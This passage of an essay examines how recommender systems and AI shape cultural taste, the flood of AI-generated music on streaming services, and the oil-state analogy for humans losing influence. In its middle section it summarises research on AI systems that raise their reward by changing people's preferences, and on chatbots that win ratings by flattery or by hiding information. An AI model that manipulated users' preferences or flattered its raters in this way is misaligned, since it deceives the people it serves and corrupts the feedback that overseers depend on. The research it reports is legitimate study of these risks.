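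He called this the dependence effect and thought it worked in two ways. People want what their neighbours have, so one household's purchases create wants in others. Firms also create wants deliberately through advertising. He put total advertising spending at about $110 billion in 1987. He compared economists who ignore this effect to a man who keeps collecting money for hospital beds while the town doctor runs over pedestrians to fill them. He concluded that in a rich society, more production may bring no more welfare than less production would. This does not apply to hunger, which people feel without advertising.

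Friedrich Hayek replied in *The 'Non Sequitur' of the 'Dependence Effect'* (1961) and treated the argument as the latest of many socialist attempts to deny scarcity. He argued that people are born wanting little more than food, shelter and sex, and learn to want nearly everything else from others. Nobody would feel a need for literature, for example, if nobody had produced any. He concluded that if learned wants were unimportant, all of human culture would be too.

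Hayek is right that a want can matter a great deal even if we learned it from others, and Galbraith concludes too quickly that "contrived" wants are "not urgent". But Galbraith also claimed that producers cannot defend their work by pointing to wants they created, and Hayek's examples do little to answer this. A novel may be worth reading, but its sales are poor evidence of that if the publisher spent a fortune creating the demand.

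Hayek also argued that although every producer tries to influence consumers, each is only one influence among many, so none of them determines what people want. This was reasonable for rival soap makers in 1961, whose customers were also influenced by parents, churches and neighbours. Those other influences matter because people's tastes can correct what is on offer only to the extent that something else shapes those tastes. Hayek's argument is therefore less reassuring when a recommender system orders most of what a person sees, or when language models produce similar stories whichever company built them.

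### Learning, institutions and sour grapes

George Stigler and Gary Becker tried to avoid the problem in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (1977) by assuming that tastes hardly change. On their account, what changes is the skill and knowledge that people build up through experience. Somebody who listens to a lot of music gets better at appreciating it, so each further hour gives her more of the enjoyment she always wanted. With heroin, by contrast, past use reduces the enjoyment a user gets from each later dose.

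This theory describes well how people come to enjoy difficult music, and it lets us judge the earlier and the later listener by the same standard. But almost any change in taste can be described as accumulated skill. If a woman who used to read novels now watches short videos for hours, she may have become very good at enjoying short videos, but we can't tell from the theory alone whether she has gained.

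In *Endogenous Preferences* (1998), Samuel Bowles argued that markets shape people's values and personalities as well as allocating goods, partly by changing which behaviour is rewarded and how parents bring up children. He drew on research by Melvin Kohn and others, who found that parents whose jobs required independent thought tended to value independence in their children, while parents in closely supervised jobs put more weight on obedience. If Bowles is right, a platform could change people's tastes by changing what they do all day, without persuading them of anything. Much of this evidence is correlational, though, and independent people may seek out jobs that require independent thought.

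Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) describes people who stop wanting something because they cannot get it. The fox in the fable cannot reach the grapes, so he decides they are sour. Elster calls this an adaptive preference and distinguishes it from deliberately learning to be content and from learning by experience. One rough test is whether the change reverses when the option becomes available again. A woman who tried city life and disliked it will probably still dislike it if she gets another chance to live there, but the fox would want the grapes again if he could reach them.

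Adaptive preferences are a problem for anyone who relies on choice to keep culture responsive. If the last live band in a town breaks up, people there may come to think live music is overrated. They would say in a survey that they were satisfied, and nobody would see any demand for a new band.

### Eight histories of the same songs

Other people's choices also affect what succeeds. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, set up a website where participants could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them from one to five stars and download them. Most of the 14,341 participants came from a website for teenagers. Some saw only the names of the songs and bands. The rest were divided into eight "worlds" and also saw how many times earlier participants in their own world had downloaded each song. Every song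 started with no downloads in each world, so the researchers could watch the same market develop eight times.

The first of two experiments showed the songs in a grid in random order. In the second, people who saw download counts also saw the songs in a single column with the most popular at the top. In both experiments, in all eight worlds, popular songs were more popular and unpopular ones less popular than among people who chose independently. Each song's share of downloads also varied more from one world to another than between random halves of the independent group. Both effects were stronger in the second experiment. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

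This is strong evidence that seeing what others choose can change which songs succeed, because interchangeable audiences were offered the same songs. It is weaker evidence that anyone's taste changed, since people might download a popular song out of curiosity without coming to like it more. Salganik and colleagues measured quality by a song's popularity in the independent group, which reflects whatever tastes those teenagers already had.

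In a follow-up, *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), Salganik and Watts showed people false counts that made the least popular songs look like the most popular. For most songs the false popularity became partly real, but the best songs eventually recovered. People also downloaded fewer songs overall. So listeners kept some judgement of their own, though the false counts led many of them to worse songs.

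### A taste that follows exposure

Suppose that exposure does change taste. Let *t* be how electronic a listener likes her music, from 0 for purely acoustic to 1 for purely electronic, and let *e* be how electronic the music she hears is. After each round of listening, her taste moves a tenth of the way towards what she heard:

*t*′ = *t* + 0.1(*e* − *t*)

If she starts at 0.3 and her feed is at 0.9, her taste moves to 0.36 after one round, about 0.41 after two and about 0.69 after ten. If her satisfaction with a feed is 1 minus the distance between the feed and her taste, the feed that would satisfy her most at the start is different from the one that would satisfy her most after ten rounds.

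| Feed | Satisfaction by her old taste (0.3) | Satisfaction by her new taste (0.69) |
|---|---|---|
| Electronic (0.9) | 0.40 | 0.79 |
| Acoustic (0.3) | 1.00 | 0.61 |

The platform could truthfully report that her satisfaction with the electronic feed had nearly doubled. By her old taste, it never improved at all.

A platform might also gain from changing her taste. Suppose it earns twice as much per point of satisfaction from electronic music, perhaps because it pays no musicians for it. The acoustic feed earns 1.00 a round. The electronic feed earns 0.80 in the first round, 0.92 in the second and 1.03 in the third, and it has made up the early shortfall by the end of the fifth. A recommender that maximized earnings one round at a time would play her acoustic music, but one that maximized earnings over five rounds would play her electronic music and change her taste.

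We can't favor her old taste just because nobody had tampered with it. Suppose that 0.3 stands for picture books and 0.9 for novels, and that the listener is a child at school. The arithmetic is the same, but most people would side with the new taste.

### When an AI can change its own score

Engineers who train AI systems usually assume a fixed reward function, which is a rule that scores each outcome. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, drop this assumption. In their model the score also depends on *θ*, the person's state of mind, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions, and the AI's actions can change *θ*. If the person scores every step as it happens, the total is

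*U* = Σ *R*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ, *s*ₜ₊₁; *θ*ₜ)

where *s*ₜ is the situation at step *t*, *a*ₜ is the AI's action and *θ*ₜ is the person's state of mind at that step.

In Carroll and colleagues' main example, an AI can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. He hates the first one and gives it −100, but it turns him into a believer, and he gives each later one +100. Over two steps the scores cancel out. Over three or more, the AI gets the highest total by converting him. Before he is converted, Bob wants the AI never to show him conspiracy theories, even if he comes to believe them, but as a believer he would always want to see them. No policy is best by both standards, and Carroll and colleagues call such a case normatively ambiguous.

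They compare eight ways to decide whose evaluation should count.

| Whose evaluation counts | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | The AI gains by making people easier to please |
| The person's at the end | The AI can ignore everything that the person wanted earlier |
| The person's at the start | Early views become locked in, or the later person is miserable |
| The one that the person would have had without the AI | The AI cannot help people to improve on it, and may still influence them badly |
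| The person's at each moment, if the AI leaves the course of their preferences unchanged | Often only doing nothing is allowed |
| The person's now, looking one step ahead | Clickbait still pays, and the AI is less capable |
| One that the designers consider correct | Somebody has to choose it, and the AI may still lead the person away from it |
| Every one that the person could come to have, each compared with having no AI | Often only doing nothing is allowed |

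Even an AI that serves a person's original wishes can have a reason to change them, as the third row shows. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet. An AI that served this ambition would push him to become one. Once he was a poet he would hate it, but an AI that still scored itself by his original ambition would keep encouraging him.

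They think recommender systems trained for long-term engagement come closest to the first row, and chatbots trained on human ratings resemble the second. Raters judge an answer after reading it, so a model can get high ratings by flattering them or hiding information.

They conclude that there may be no straightforward solution. Their examples are very simple and assume that designers know exactly what each version of a person would want, which nobody does. They say this strengthens the conclusion, because the difficulty remains even with perfect information. They also observe that the influence on Bob can seem desirable if the story changes but the mathematics stays the same, much as the influence on the listener does when books replace music. We may therefore be unable to tell from the formal structure whether an AI has taught somebody or manipulated them.

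Some of the same researchers had earlier proposed a way to check a recommender before deploying it. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) trained a model on records of what users saw and chose, then used it to predict how a new recommender would change users' preferences. They compared these changes with those expected under random recommendations, which they used to approximate "natural" changes. In a simulation, a recommender that planned ahead drove users' preferences towards a single point, and one that didn't plan ahead did the same to a lesser degree. On their measure, the recommender that planned ahead was 35% worse than the one that didn't, which was in turn 40% worse than a recommender penalised for manipulating preferences.

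The users were simulated, and the researchers acknowledged that nobody had yet measured how much manipulation happens in practice. Random recommendations are also an odd baseline. Without recommender systems, people would get their tastes from radio stations, friends and grandmothers, and none of these choose at random.

It is unclear how many real feeds plan ahead in this way. The 2022 paper cites significant gains from work led by YouTube, Meta and others, but *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) describes such methods as largely experimental and not yet widely deployed. A feed that doesn't plan can still narrow what is on offer. *Socially-Aware Recommender Systems Mitigate Opinion Clusterization* (Schüepp, Dörfler and colleagues, 2026) models creators who adjust their work to the audience the recommender sends them. In this model, creators end up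 in clusters if the recommender always shows users content that matches their existing opinions. Taking account of users' wider social networks reduces the clustering but gives users content that fits them less closely.

### What experiments with people have found

Experiments with people show weaker effects than these models do. Naijia Liu and colleagues, in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (2025), ran four experiments with nearly 9,000 people on an imitation of YouTube. They slanted the recommendations to create filter bubbles and "rabbit holes", but found only limited effects on participants' policy opinions. Because the exposure was short, the results are good evidence against rapid conversion but little evidence about the effect of years of viewing.

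In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025), Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues changed how much partisan hostility 1,256 users of X saw in their feeds over ten days. Users who saw less hostility felt warmer towards the opposing party by about two points on a 100-point scale, and those who saw more felt colder by about the same amount.

The most relevant result is in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), by Germain Gauthier and colleagues. They randomly assigned users to X's algorithmic feed or a chronological one for seven weeks in 2023. People who switched to the algorithm became more conservative on some issues, but people who switched away from it did not become comparably less conservative. The algorithm had apparently led users to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after it was turned off.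 Neither switch significantly changed which party people identified with.

Conversation with AI can have larger effects. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 language models on nearly 77,000 people and 707 political issues. Training a model to persuade raised its persuasiveness by as much as 51%, and changing its instructions by as much as 27%. Both had larger effects than making the model bigger or tailoring its arguments to each person. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

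Persuasion can help people too. Thomas Costello and colleagues reported in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024) that people's belief in a conspiracy theory fell by about 20% on average after they discussed it with GPT-4 Turbo, and that the effect lasted for at least two months.

Nearly all of this evidence concerns political opinions, and persuading someone that a policy will work is different from changing what they enjoy. None of these experiments lasted long enough to show whether a decade of machine-made songs would change musical taste. They do suggest that the size of the effect depends a good deal on the designers' goals.

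### Whether people would notice

In theory, people who notice their views drifting can resist. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (Mollabagher and Naghizadeh, 2025) models users who click less whenever their opinion has moved too far from where it started. If recommendations and friends' opinions are far enough from a user's starting point, the chance of clicking eventually falls to zero. The recommender then has no direct effect, although it can still influence the user through friends who keep clicking.

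In this model, people also tend to return to their original opinion when they stop clicking. Suppose a user without friends starts at 0, on a scale from −1 to 1, and the platform always recommends 1. If the next opinion is 40% the original one, 30% the current one and 30% the recommendation, constant clicking brings the user to about 0.43. Three rounds without clicking then bring the opinion below 0.04. By contrast, the listener's taste for electronic music would stay at 0.69 if she stopped listening, because nothing in the equation for her taste pulls it back. The results from X suggest that real opinions can also stay shifted.

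The defence works only if people remember where they started and still care about it. Sahoo, who thinks cultural loss makes itself hard to notice, doubts they would. He therefore wants his citizen assemblies to set binding rules for each new class of cultural AI before companies can deploy it.

He argues that memetic capture is self-concealing but doesn't test this, and his definition makes it difficult to test. He defines capture as a process in which machines displace people from cultural evolution and people can no longer recognise the displacement, so any displacement they do recognise doesn't count. One can still ask how often people fail to notice that a cultural product is bad for them.

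Two studies of social media suggest that the answer varies. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid people to stay off Facebook for four weeks. They reported slightly higher well-being, and after the payments ended they used Facebook much less than others did. Some had apparently overrated Facebook while using it, which supports Sahoo. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2025), Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues found that American students wanted an average of $59 to give up TikTok for a month if their fellow students kept it, but would pay $28 for everyone to give it up together. These students recognized the harm but stayed on TikTok because everyone else did.

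Cultural harm can be partly hidden, but a few weeks away from a product can reveal some of it, and some people see it without taking a break. The students could also remember life before TikTok. Children who grow up with a product have no such memory, though they can still find comparisons in older people, other countries, and old books and recordings. The harm would be much better hidden if one kind of machine-made culture spread everywhere and few people looked at anything older.

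Sahoo's assemblies have a related weakness, because their members would arrive with values that earlier feeds had already influenced. If culture's influence makes a community's approval suspect after deployment, its approval beforehand is suspect too, though perhaps less so, because the product under review has not yet had any effect. Sahoo also accepts that a community may legitimately choose machine-made culture, and that his framework must respect that choice while leaving the community able to change course later.

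### Standards for a changed taste

One way to decide whether a new taste should count is to ask whether the person would endorse it on reflection. The listener might stop trusting her enthusiasm for electronic music if she learned that the platform earns twice as much from it. This test would expose some manipulation, but it could fail for Bob, who could read a full account of how he became a believer and be grateful that he did. Also asking Bob as he was before the change would protect him. But a ten-year-old may find the tastes of her thirty-year-old self dull or disgusting, and few people would let the child veto them.

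We can avoid choosing between the two selves by judging how the taste formed. A change seems fairer if nobody deceived the person, alternatives stayed within reach, and whoever shaped the taste did not profit regardless of whether the change helped. By this standard, a school that introduces a child to novels does well and the electronic feed does badly. But in the original music experiment, which songs succeeded depended heavily on chance, even though nobody lied to the participants and they were free to ignore the download counts. A fair process can also lead to harmful tastes, as when children learn to love sugar from generous grandparents.

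Some measures of welfare do not depend on taste. Parents can count how often a baby wakes, and a doctor can check the teeth of a child who prefers packaged food to manioc porridge. Reported happiness is less independent, because people who have adapted to a poor situation may say they are content. Somebody also has to decide what to measure, and health measures are little help in judging most art. The listener whose taste moved from 0.3 to 0.69, for example, may sleep as well as she did before.

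It seems reasonable to let measures of welfare overrule taste where the harm is physical and fairly clear. In other cases, the process that formed the taste is probably the better guide, because people can examine it without first agreeing on which taste is right. In the listener's case, they would need to know who chose the electronic feed, what the choosers gained from it, and how easily she could have found anything else.

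## Art and music once machines supply much of it

Music streaming is a good test of these worries because machines already supply much of the new music and the services count every play. In June 2026, the French service Deezer received about 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day. On peak days they made up more than half of all new uploads, up from roughly 10% in January 2025, according to The Next Web's *Over half the music uploaded to Deezer is now AI* (2026). The daily number was much the same in November, according to The Straits Times's *Deezer to launch AI music filter as survey finds user demand*.

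People hardly listen to AI tracks. Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026) reports that they get 1% to 3% of streams. Deezer also judged up to 85% of their streams in 2025 to be fraudulent, compared with 8% across its whole catalogue. Genuine listening to AI tracks could therefore be as little as 0.15% to 0.45% of all streams. AppleInsider's *AI songs are flooding Apple Music but nobody is actually listening* quotes an Apple Music vice president, who said in April that more than a third of the tracks the service received were entirely AI but that they got less than 0.5% of listening.

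Listeners' preferences alone do not explain these low figures. Deezer keeps the AI tracks it detects out of recommendations and editorial playlists, and attributes their small audience to this. Most other music also gets few plays. *The AI Music Streaming Flood* (Ingham, 2026) cites industry data showing that, of the 253 million tracks on streaming services at the end of 2025, about 88% had fewer than 1,000 plays that year and 55 million had none.

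Ingham also calculated from Deezer's figures that human uploads barely changed, from about 90,000 a day in January 2025 to about 95,000 in April 2026. By this measure, machines added to human output instead of replacing it. But uploads are a crude measure of displacement, because the human total includes any AI tracks that Deezer missed and music that people made partly with AI. It also doesn't show whether composers who used to live on advertising jingles still get work. Nearly a quarter of music creators' income is at risk by 2028, according to an industry study in which Deezer took part, though this is a forecast by people with a stake in the matter.

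Many listeners have machine-made music in their playlists without knowing it. *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) describes a poll of 9,000 people in eight countries, in which 74% of streaming users thought they had no fully AI-generated tracks in their playlists. But of more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer from other services in October 2026, 57% had at least one. These were different groups of people, and a single track was enough to count someone in the 57%. If everyone had 500 songs and one song in 600 were AI-generated, about 57% would have at least one by chance.

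### Bots that listen to machine-made songs

Songs can earn money without a human audience. NDTV Profit's *The $8 Million Beat* describes how Michael Smith of North Carolina ran as many as 10,000 fake accounts at a time between 2017 and 2024. The accounts played hundreds of thousands of AI-generated songs billions of times. In April 2023, they played his songs 80.9 million times through YouTube Music's family plans, compared with 9.3 million family-plan plays for all of Taylor Swift's music. Smith collected more than $8 million in royalties, and in October 2026 an American judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison.

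Millions of plays of one unknown song would have looked suspicious, so he used AI to generate a catalogue larger than any band could have recorded and spread the plays across it.

The money came from real people. Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026) explains that Spotify, Apple Music and several other services pay pro rata, so each artist's pay depends on the artist's share of all streams. The money comes from a pool funded by subscriptions and advertising, as Leong (2026) notes in *AI Music Fraudster Forced To Face The Music With 18-Month Sentence*. An artist with *s* streams out of a total of *S* receives

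Payment = pool × *s* / *S*

Suppose the pool is $1 million and there are 100 million genuine streams. A singer with 100,000 of them gets $1,000. If bots add 5 million streams, the singer gets $952 and the fraudster gets about $47,600. The bots' subscriptions also add to the pool, so the fraud is profitable only if the bots take out more than they put in. Smith's lawyers argued that he did negligible harm to each artist, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *How did this man outstream Taylor Swift on YouTube Music?*. That may be true, but small losses to many artists add up to millions of dollars.

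The loop has no human makers or listeners, but it depends completely on people's money. This dependence gives people very little protection, because a subscriber can skip a song she dislikes but can't withhold her money from one she has never heard of. Smith's songs hardly count as culture, because nobody acquired them. Their false plays diverted money from people who make music for an audience, and could mislead anyone who used play counts to judge what listeners like.

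But if AI tracks also got at most 3% of Deezer's streams in 2025, fraudulent plays of those tracks made up no more than about 2.6% of all streams. Fraudulent plays were 8% of all streams, so at least two thirds of them must have been of other music.

### Whether people can tell the difference, and whether they mind

Deezer's 2025 poll included a blind test with two AI songs and one real song, and 97% of people could not tell the difference. This result is hard to interpret because Deezer does not explain the scoring. If passing meant labelling all three songs correctly, people tossing a coin for each song would have passed 12.5% of the time, far more often than the 3% who did. Perhaps most people took the AI songs for human ones, or many answered that they didn't know. Three songs are also too few to represent either kind of music. Deezer also licenses software that detects AI music, so it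 benefits if people think they can't detect it themselves.

Research on images gives a less dramatic result. *Unlimited Editions* (Leitch and Chen, 2025) cites an experiment in which people identified machine-generated artworks with 56% accuracy, slightly better than chance. It also summarises experiments in which people rated AI-generated art lower once they learned its origin. In one, people also found such work less authentic, less creative and less moving. In another, the bias was strongest when people judged a work's deeper meaning and worth rather than its surface beauty. Viewers generally preferred collaborations between people and machines to fully automated work.

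All these studies predate today's image generators, which make better pictures, so the detection result may well be out of date. The result about labels is more likely to hold, because people who rate a picture lower because of its origin may do so however good it looks.

For music, Deezer's polls show what people say they would do with a labelled track, which is weaker evidence than a change in their ratings. According to Music Week's *Deezer/Ipsos survey reveals 1 in 2 users now have AI music* (2026), 43% of streaming users said they would skip a fully AI-generated track without listening. In the same poll, 61% said they would listen to one at least once out of curiosity, so some people must have said both. Deezer's chief executive, Alexis Lanternier, told Reuters that people who like an AI song replay it as they would any other but feel much less attached to the artist. If he is right,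 an AI act whose music is labelled may lose fans but still get nearly as many plays.

Leitch and Chen argue that AI art loses its value because the supply is endless, whereas every human artist dies and leaves a limited body of work. A new painting that perfectly imitates Renoir's style is still not a Renoir. This argument fits the market for famous painters well, because buyers there pay partly for scarcity. But a hotel that wants a pleasant picture in every bedroom doesn't care whether the supply is endless, so the scarcity of human art does little to protect illustrators who depend on such customers.

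The history of painting gives some reason to hope that human creators will move to new kinds of work instead of stopping. When photographers mastered accurate depiction in the nineteenth century, painters were free to try casual everyday scenes and, later, abstraction. The comparison is imperfect, because somebody still had to choose what to photograph, whereas people can now have machines generate thousands of pictures without looking at them.

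### What platforms do about it

Platforms mainly use labels to help listeners make an informed choice. Deezer tags albums that contain fully AI-generated tracks, and YouTube Music labels every track made with AI, according to Mediasat's *Spotify pulls over 50 million AI slop tracks from recommendations* (2026). Spotify labels artists more than tracks, and since September 2026 it has put an "AI Persona" badge on profiles that do not represent a real person. Human musicians who use AI can disclose it in a song's credits but don't have to.

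Labels are useful only if they are accurate. The Los Angeles Times article *Spotify to label 'AI personas' and exclude AI music from personal recommendations* (2026) quotes Tiffany Naiman, director of music industry programmes at UCLA, who wonders whether the process will also catch real artists. Spotify uses human reviewers as well as software and lets artists appeal. Deezer claims that its detector misses about 2 in 1,000 AI tracks and wrongly flags fewer than 1 in 10,000 human ones. With 90,000 uploads of each kind a day, it would miss about 180 AI tracks and wrongly flag up to nine human ones. That is a very good record if the claim is true, but it could still mean wrongly flagging about 3,300 human tracks a year. Partly AI-generated music is harder to detect, so a musician who generates everything except the vocals may escape the label.

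Keeping AI music out of recommendations is meant to save listeners' attention for human musicians. Deezer excludes every fully AI-generated track it detects. Spotify excludes AI personas, unless a listener already follows them, and more than 50 million tracks that it classed as spam or low-quality "slop" in 2026. Spotify reports a marked fall in complaints about such tracks but gives no figures. AI music's low share of listening on Deezer is consistent with success, but its share on Apple is also tiny, so lack of interest may explain much of it. A fair test would be to recommend AI tracks to some randomly chosen listeners and not to others.

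Royalty rules protect musicians' income. Tidal pays no royalties on fully AI-generated music. Deezer removes fraudulent streams from the royalty pool but pays for the rest because it reasons that listeners wanted them. Spotify pays nothing for any song with fewer than 1,000 streams a year. According to Daily Sabah's *Spotify blocks over 50M AI-generated, spam tracks from recommendations*, tracks that are very likely AI-generated are ten times more likely than others to fall below this threshold.

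But Ingham's figures suggest that most human music also falls below the threshold, so a beginner who records her own lullabies will usually earn nothing. The threshold might not have stopped Smith, either. If his bots had kept up their April 2023 rate and divided their plays evenly among 200,000 songs, each song would have had about 4,900 plays a year. The threshold does make fraud harder by preventing people from spreading plays even more thinly.

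Bandcamp, where people buy music directly, has banned AI-generated music. If it can detect such music, buyers there can still expect human work. Publishers of books and magazines have also restricted what they accept, though often just to keep up with the volume. *After One-Click Video* (Zou and Xu, 2026) describes a science fiction magazine that blocked more than 500 machine-generated submissions in the first 20 days of February 2023, then closed submissions to everyone because its editors could not review them all. Amazon later limited each self-publishing account to three new books a day. That still allows more than 1,000 books a year, so the limit can hardly be meant to ensure that people write the books.

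### How pay affects who keeps creating

A platform might keep people creating without having to detect AI at all. In *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation*, Chaimanowong (2026) models creators with different tastes, who can each make one work by hand at a cost, use AI for free, or give up. A person who works by hand makes what she likes. A person who uses AI gets something at random from whatever the AI tends to produce. A work of a given kind earns its creator

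*V* = (1 − *γ*) × (*p* / *q*)^*α*

where *p* is the share of the audience that wants this kind of work, *q* is the amount of it on the platform as a share of the maximum possible supply, and *γ* is the platform's cut. The exponent *α*, between 0 and 1, determines how quickly earnings fall as the supply grows.

Suppose half the musicians and half the audience prefer pop, the other half prefer folk, and 90% of the AI's songs are pop. Let *γ* and *α* both be 0.5, and let a handmade song cost 0.2. All the pop musicians and about 55% of the folk musicians then switch to AI. The other folk musicians keep working by hand because folk songs become scarce enough to earn 0.65 each, compared with 0.42 for pop. But folk makes up only 30% of the songs, although half the audience prefers it. Chaimanowong reaches the same general conclusion, that AI oversupplies some parts of the market and undersupplies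 niches.

If the platform now pays a bonus of 0.1 for every folk song, however its creator made it, about 63% of folk musicians work by hand and folk rises to 38% of the songs. The platform doesn't need to detect AI use, because people who use AI seldom get a folk song and so seldom earn the bonus. But in this example, the bonus costs the platform more than five times what it brings in. Chaimanowong finds that a compensation scheme can raise a platform's profit, but that evidently depends on factors such as the platform's cut and the cost of working by hand.

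The model's main weakness is its assumption that AI users have little control over what they get. Someone who can ask for a folk song could collect the bonus with no effort, and the scheme would pay for more AI folk music. The model also treats human and AI songs of the same kind as equally good, which leaves out listeners who care who made them.

### Whether audiences still have a say

Machines have so far displaced people least from creating music. People upload about as much music as before, even if some of them earn less. Machines have displaced people more from passing music on. Recommender systems now do much of what radio presenters and friends used to do, and this began before AI could write songs. Listeners still judge what they hear, and bots have only imitated their judgement.

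Spotify's exclusions are some evidence that this judgement still counts. Engadget's *Spotify is dancing around its AI 'slop and spam' problem* (2026) describes how the company looked at which songs people skipped, ignored or complained about, found that they tended to reject those it had classed as slop or spam, and changed its recommendations. The article argues that Spotify should delete these tracks, or at least let users block all AI music. It notes that AI acts still attract large audiences, including Breaking Rust, which has around 700,000 monthly listeners and topped a Billboard download chart in 2025. But some of those listeners presumably like the songs, and deleting the songs would override their choice. An optional filter, such as the one Deezer planned for December 2026, better respects both these listeners and those who don't want AI music.

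Audiences could lose influence simply because there is too much to watch and hear. Zou and Xu model video platforms that show each new item to a few users and promote it if they respond well. Suppose 90% of good items and 10% of mediocre ones pass this test. If 5% of new items are good, about 32% of the items that pass are good. If mediocre items multiply until only 0.05% of new items are good, fewer than 0.5% of those that pass are good, even though viewers judge as accurately as before. More items also leave fewer viewers to test each one. In their simulation, the system still works with three times as much new content, but with ten times as much, only about 12% of the items that reach the top are good.

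The model covers free platforms funded by advertising, not subscription services, where people often come for particular works, and its numbers are invented. Still, everyone's listening time is limited, and Deezer's daily intake grew by about 70% in the fifteen months to April 2026. This is well short of a threefold increase, so the model gives no reason to think that music listeners have already lost their influence.

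The supply may grow much faster. Ingham reports that Gustav Söderström, one of Spotify's co-chief executives, called the growing catalogue good for the company because it makes recommendations more important. The other, Alex Norström, said that a new tool for AI remixes could turn one song into 10,000 or even 100,000. Listeners could try only a tiny fraction of those versions, and Spotify's software would largely decide which ones.

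## The comparison between oil states and cultural institutions that no longer need creators

A streaming service that can fill its playlists with machine-made songs has less reason to fear that musicians will leave. Oil states are a partial precedent, because their rulers' income depends little on most citizens' work. Political scientists call them rentier states, meaning states that get their money mainly from outside income, such as oil revenue, rather than from taxes on their citizens.

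### Taxes and bargaining

Economists use "rent" for income that comes more from owning something scarce, such as an oil field, than from working. According to Ross's *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), Hussein Mahdavy gave "rentier state" its current meaning in 1970, when he applied it to states that receive substantial rents from abroad.

Beblawi (1987), in *The Rentier State in the Arab World*, narrowed the definition of a rentier state to one where foreign rent dominates the economy, the government receives most of it, and only a few people help to produce it. In the Arab oil states of his time, oil supplied over 90% of government revenue but employed no more than 2% to 3% of the labour force. A country that lives on tourism is not a rentier state if most of its people work to earn that income, even if the tourists come for its natural beaches.

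A ruler who lives on taxes needs people to earn money and hand over some of it, so those people can ask for something in return. Historians have traced the demand for representation in early modern England and France to kings' attempts to raise taxes. A ruler with oil income doesn't need to make this bargain. Beblawi describes an oil state's budget as a promise to spend money while asking citizens for almost nothing, and he thinks they demand much less say in politics as a result. In the early 1950s Kuwait's ruler, Sheikh Abdullah al-Salim, even bought land from notable families at prices unrelated, or nearly so, to its market value.

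People can live very well under this arrangement. Public services in the oil states were usually adequate and sometimes excellent, according to Beblawi, and cost their users little or nothing. But they came partly as favours from the ruler, so people had little recourse if he withdrew them.

Not every specialist accepts the link with taxes. Ross quotes John Waterbury, who found that heavy taxation in the Middle East had provoked revolts but hardly any demands for rulers to account for the money. Perhaps a ruler's need for people's money gives them power only where they can organise and negotiate.

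### Tests of the theory

Ross compared 113 states between 1971 and 1997. He scored each government from 0 to 10, with 10 the most democratic, and his main result was roughly

Democracy = *a* − 0.035 × oil − 0.046 × minerals + other factors

Oil and minerals are measured by their exports as a percentage of GDP five years earlier. The other factors include income, the Muslim share of the population, membership of the OECD (a club of mostly rich countries) and how democratic the country already was. By this estimate, a state as reliant on oil as Nigeria or Kuwait, where oil exports were worth about 45% of GDP, would lose 1.5 points on the democracy scale.

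Exports of food and other farm products had no such effect. This fits the theory, because farming employs many people and its profits rarely go straight to the state. Oil also did more harm in poor countries. In a country of 20 million people, an oil discovery worth $10 billion a year would lower the score by 0.93 points if the average income were $800, but by 0.16 points if it were $8,000.

Ross then tested whether taxes explained the link. Controlling for personal and corporate taxes reduced the estimated effect of oil by 17%, and controlling for government spending reduced it by 7%. These results support the theory but leave most of oil's effect unexplained. The influence of taxes also faded within two or three years. This weakens any comparison with culture, because such a comparison relies on the idea that people lose influence when those in power stop needing their contributions.

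A bigger problem is that oil was no longer statistically significant in a fixed-effects test that Ross reports in a footnote. This test compares each country with itself over time, which removes permanent differences between countries. Something else about the oil countries, such as their earlier history, might have kept them autocratic.

In 2011 Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo raised this objection using data from 1800 to 2006. They found no general tendency for countries to become less democratic as they relied more on oil and minerals. When they plotted 53 such countries individually, they judged that eight fitted the theory, 19 showed the opposite pattern and 26 had no clear pattern.

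*The Big Oil Change* (Andersen and Ross, 2014) replies that most of those two centuries have little to do with the theory. No country produced even $100 worth of oil per person before 1918. Until the late 1960s a handful of international companies took most of the profits from non-Western oil, and then governments nationalised the industry. By one estimate, governments' share of the profits rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974. Between 1940 and 1980, oil producers and other countries became democracies at almost exactly the same rate, but after 1980 the other countries did so more than twice as often as the oil producers.

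Andersen and Ross also object that much of the earlier study compared oil countries only with their own past. Oil countries became somewhat more democratic after the mid-1970s, but countries without oil democratized much more. When they allow oil's effect to change in the early 1980s, they find that oil held democracy back, even using Haber and Menaldo's data and fixed effects.

Their reply is persuasive about the timing, but Ross was defending his own earlier claim, and the size of the effect depends on the year they choose for the change. An extra $2,618 of oil income per person lowers a country's democracy score over five years by 1 point out of 100 if the change came in 1980, and by 4.7 points if it came in 1984. They also admit they cannot prove nationalisation was the cause. O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent, in *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?*, tried several methods and measures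 of democracy and found no robust long-run effect of oil income. Oil money probably did help autocrats survive the 1980s and 1990s, when many other autocracies fell, but it is much less certain that it did so by freeing them from the need to tax.

### From states to companies

*Gradual Disempowerment* uses the oil states as a warning about governments. Kulveit and colleagues argue that states built schools and extended political rights partly because they needed educated workers, motivated soldiers and taxpayers. If AI produced most of the wealth, states could tax its profits instead and would have less reason to keep citizens productive or listen to them. Distributing the money to citizens would not restore the old relationship, because they would depend on the state's payments while the state no longer depended on their taxes.

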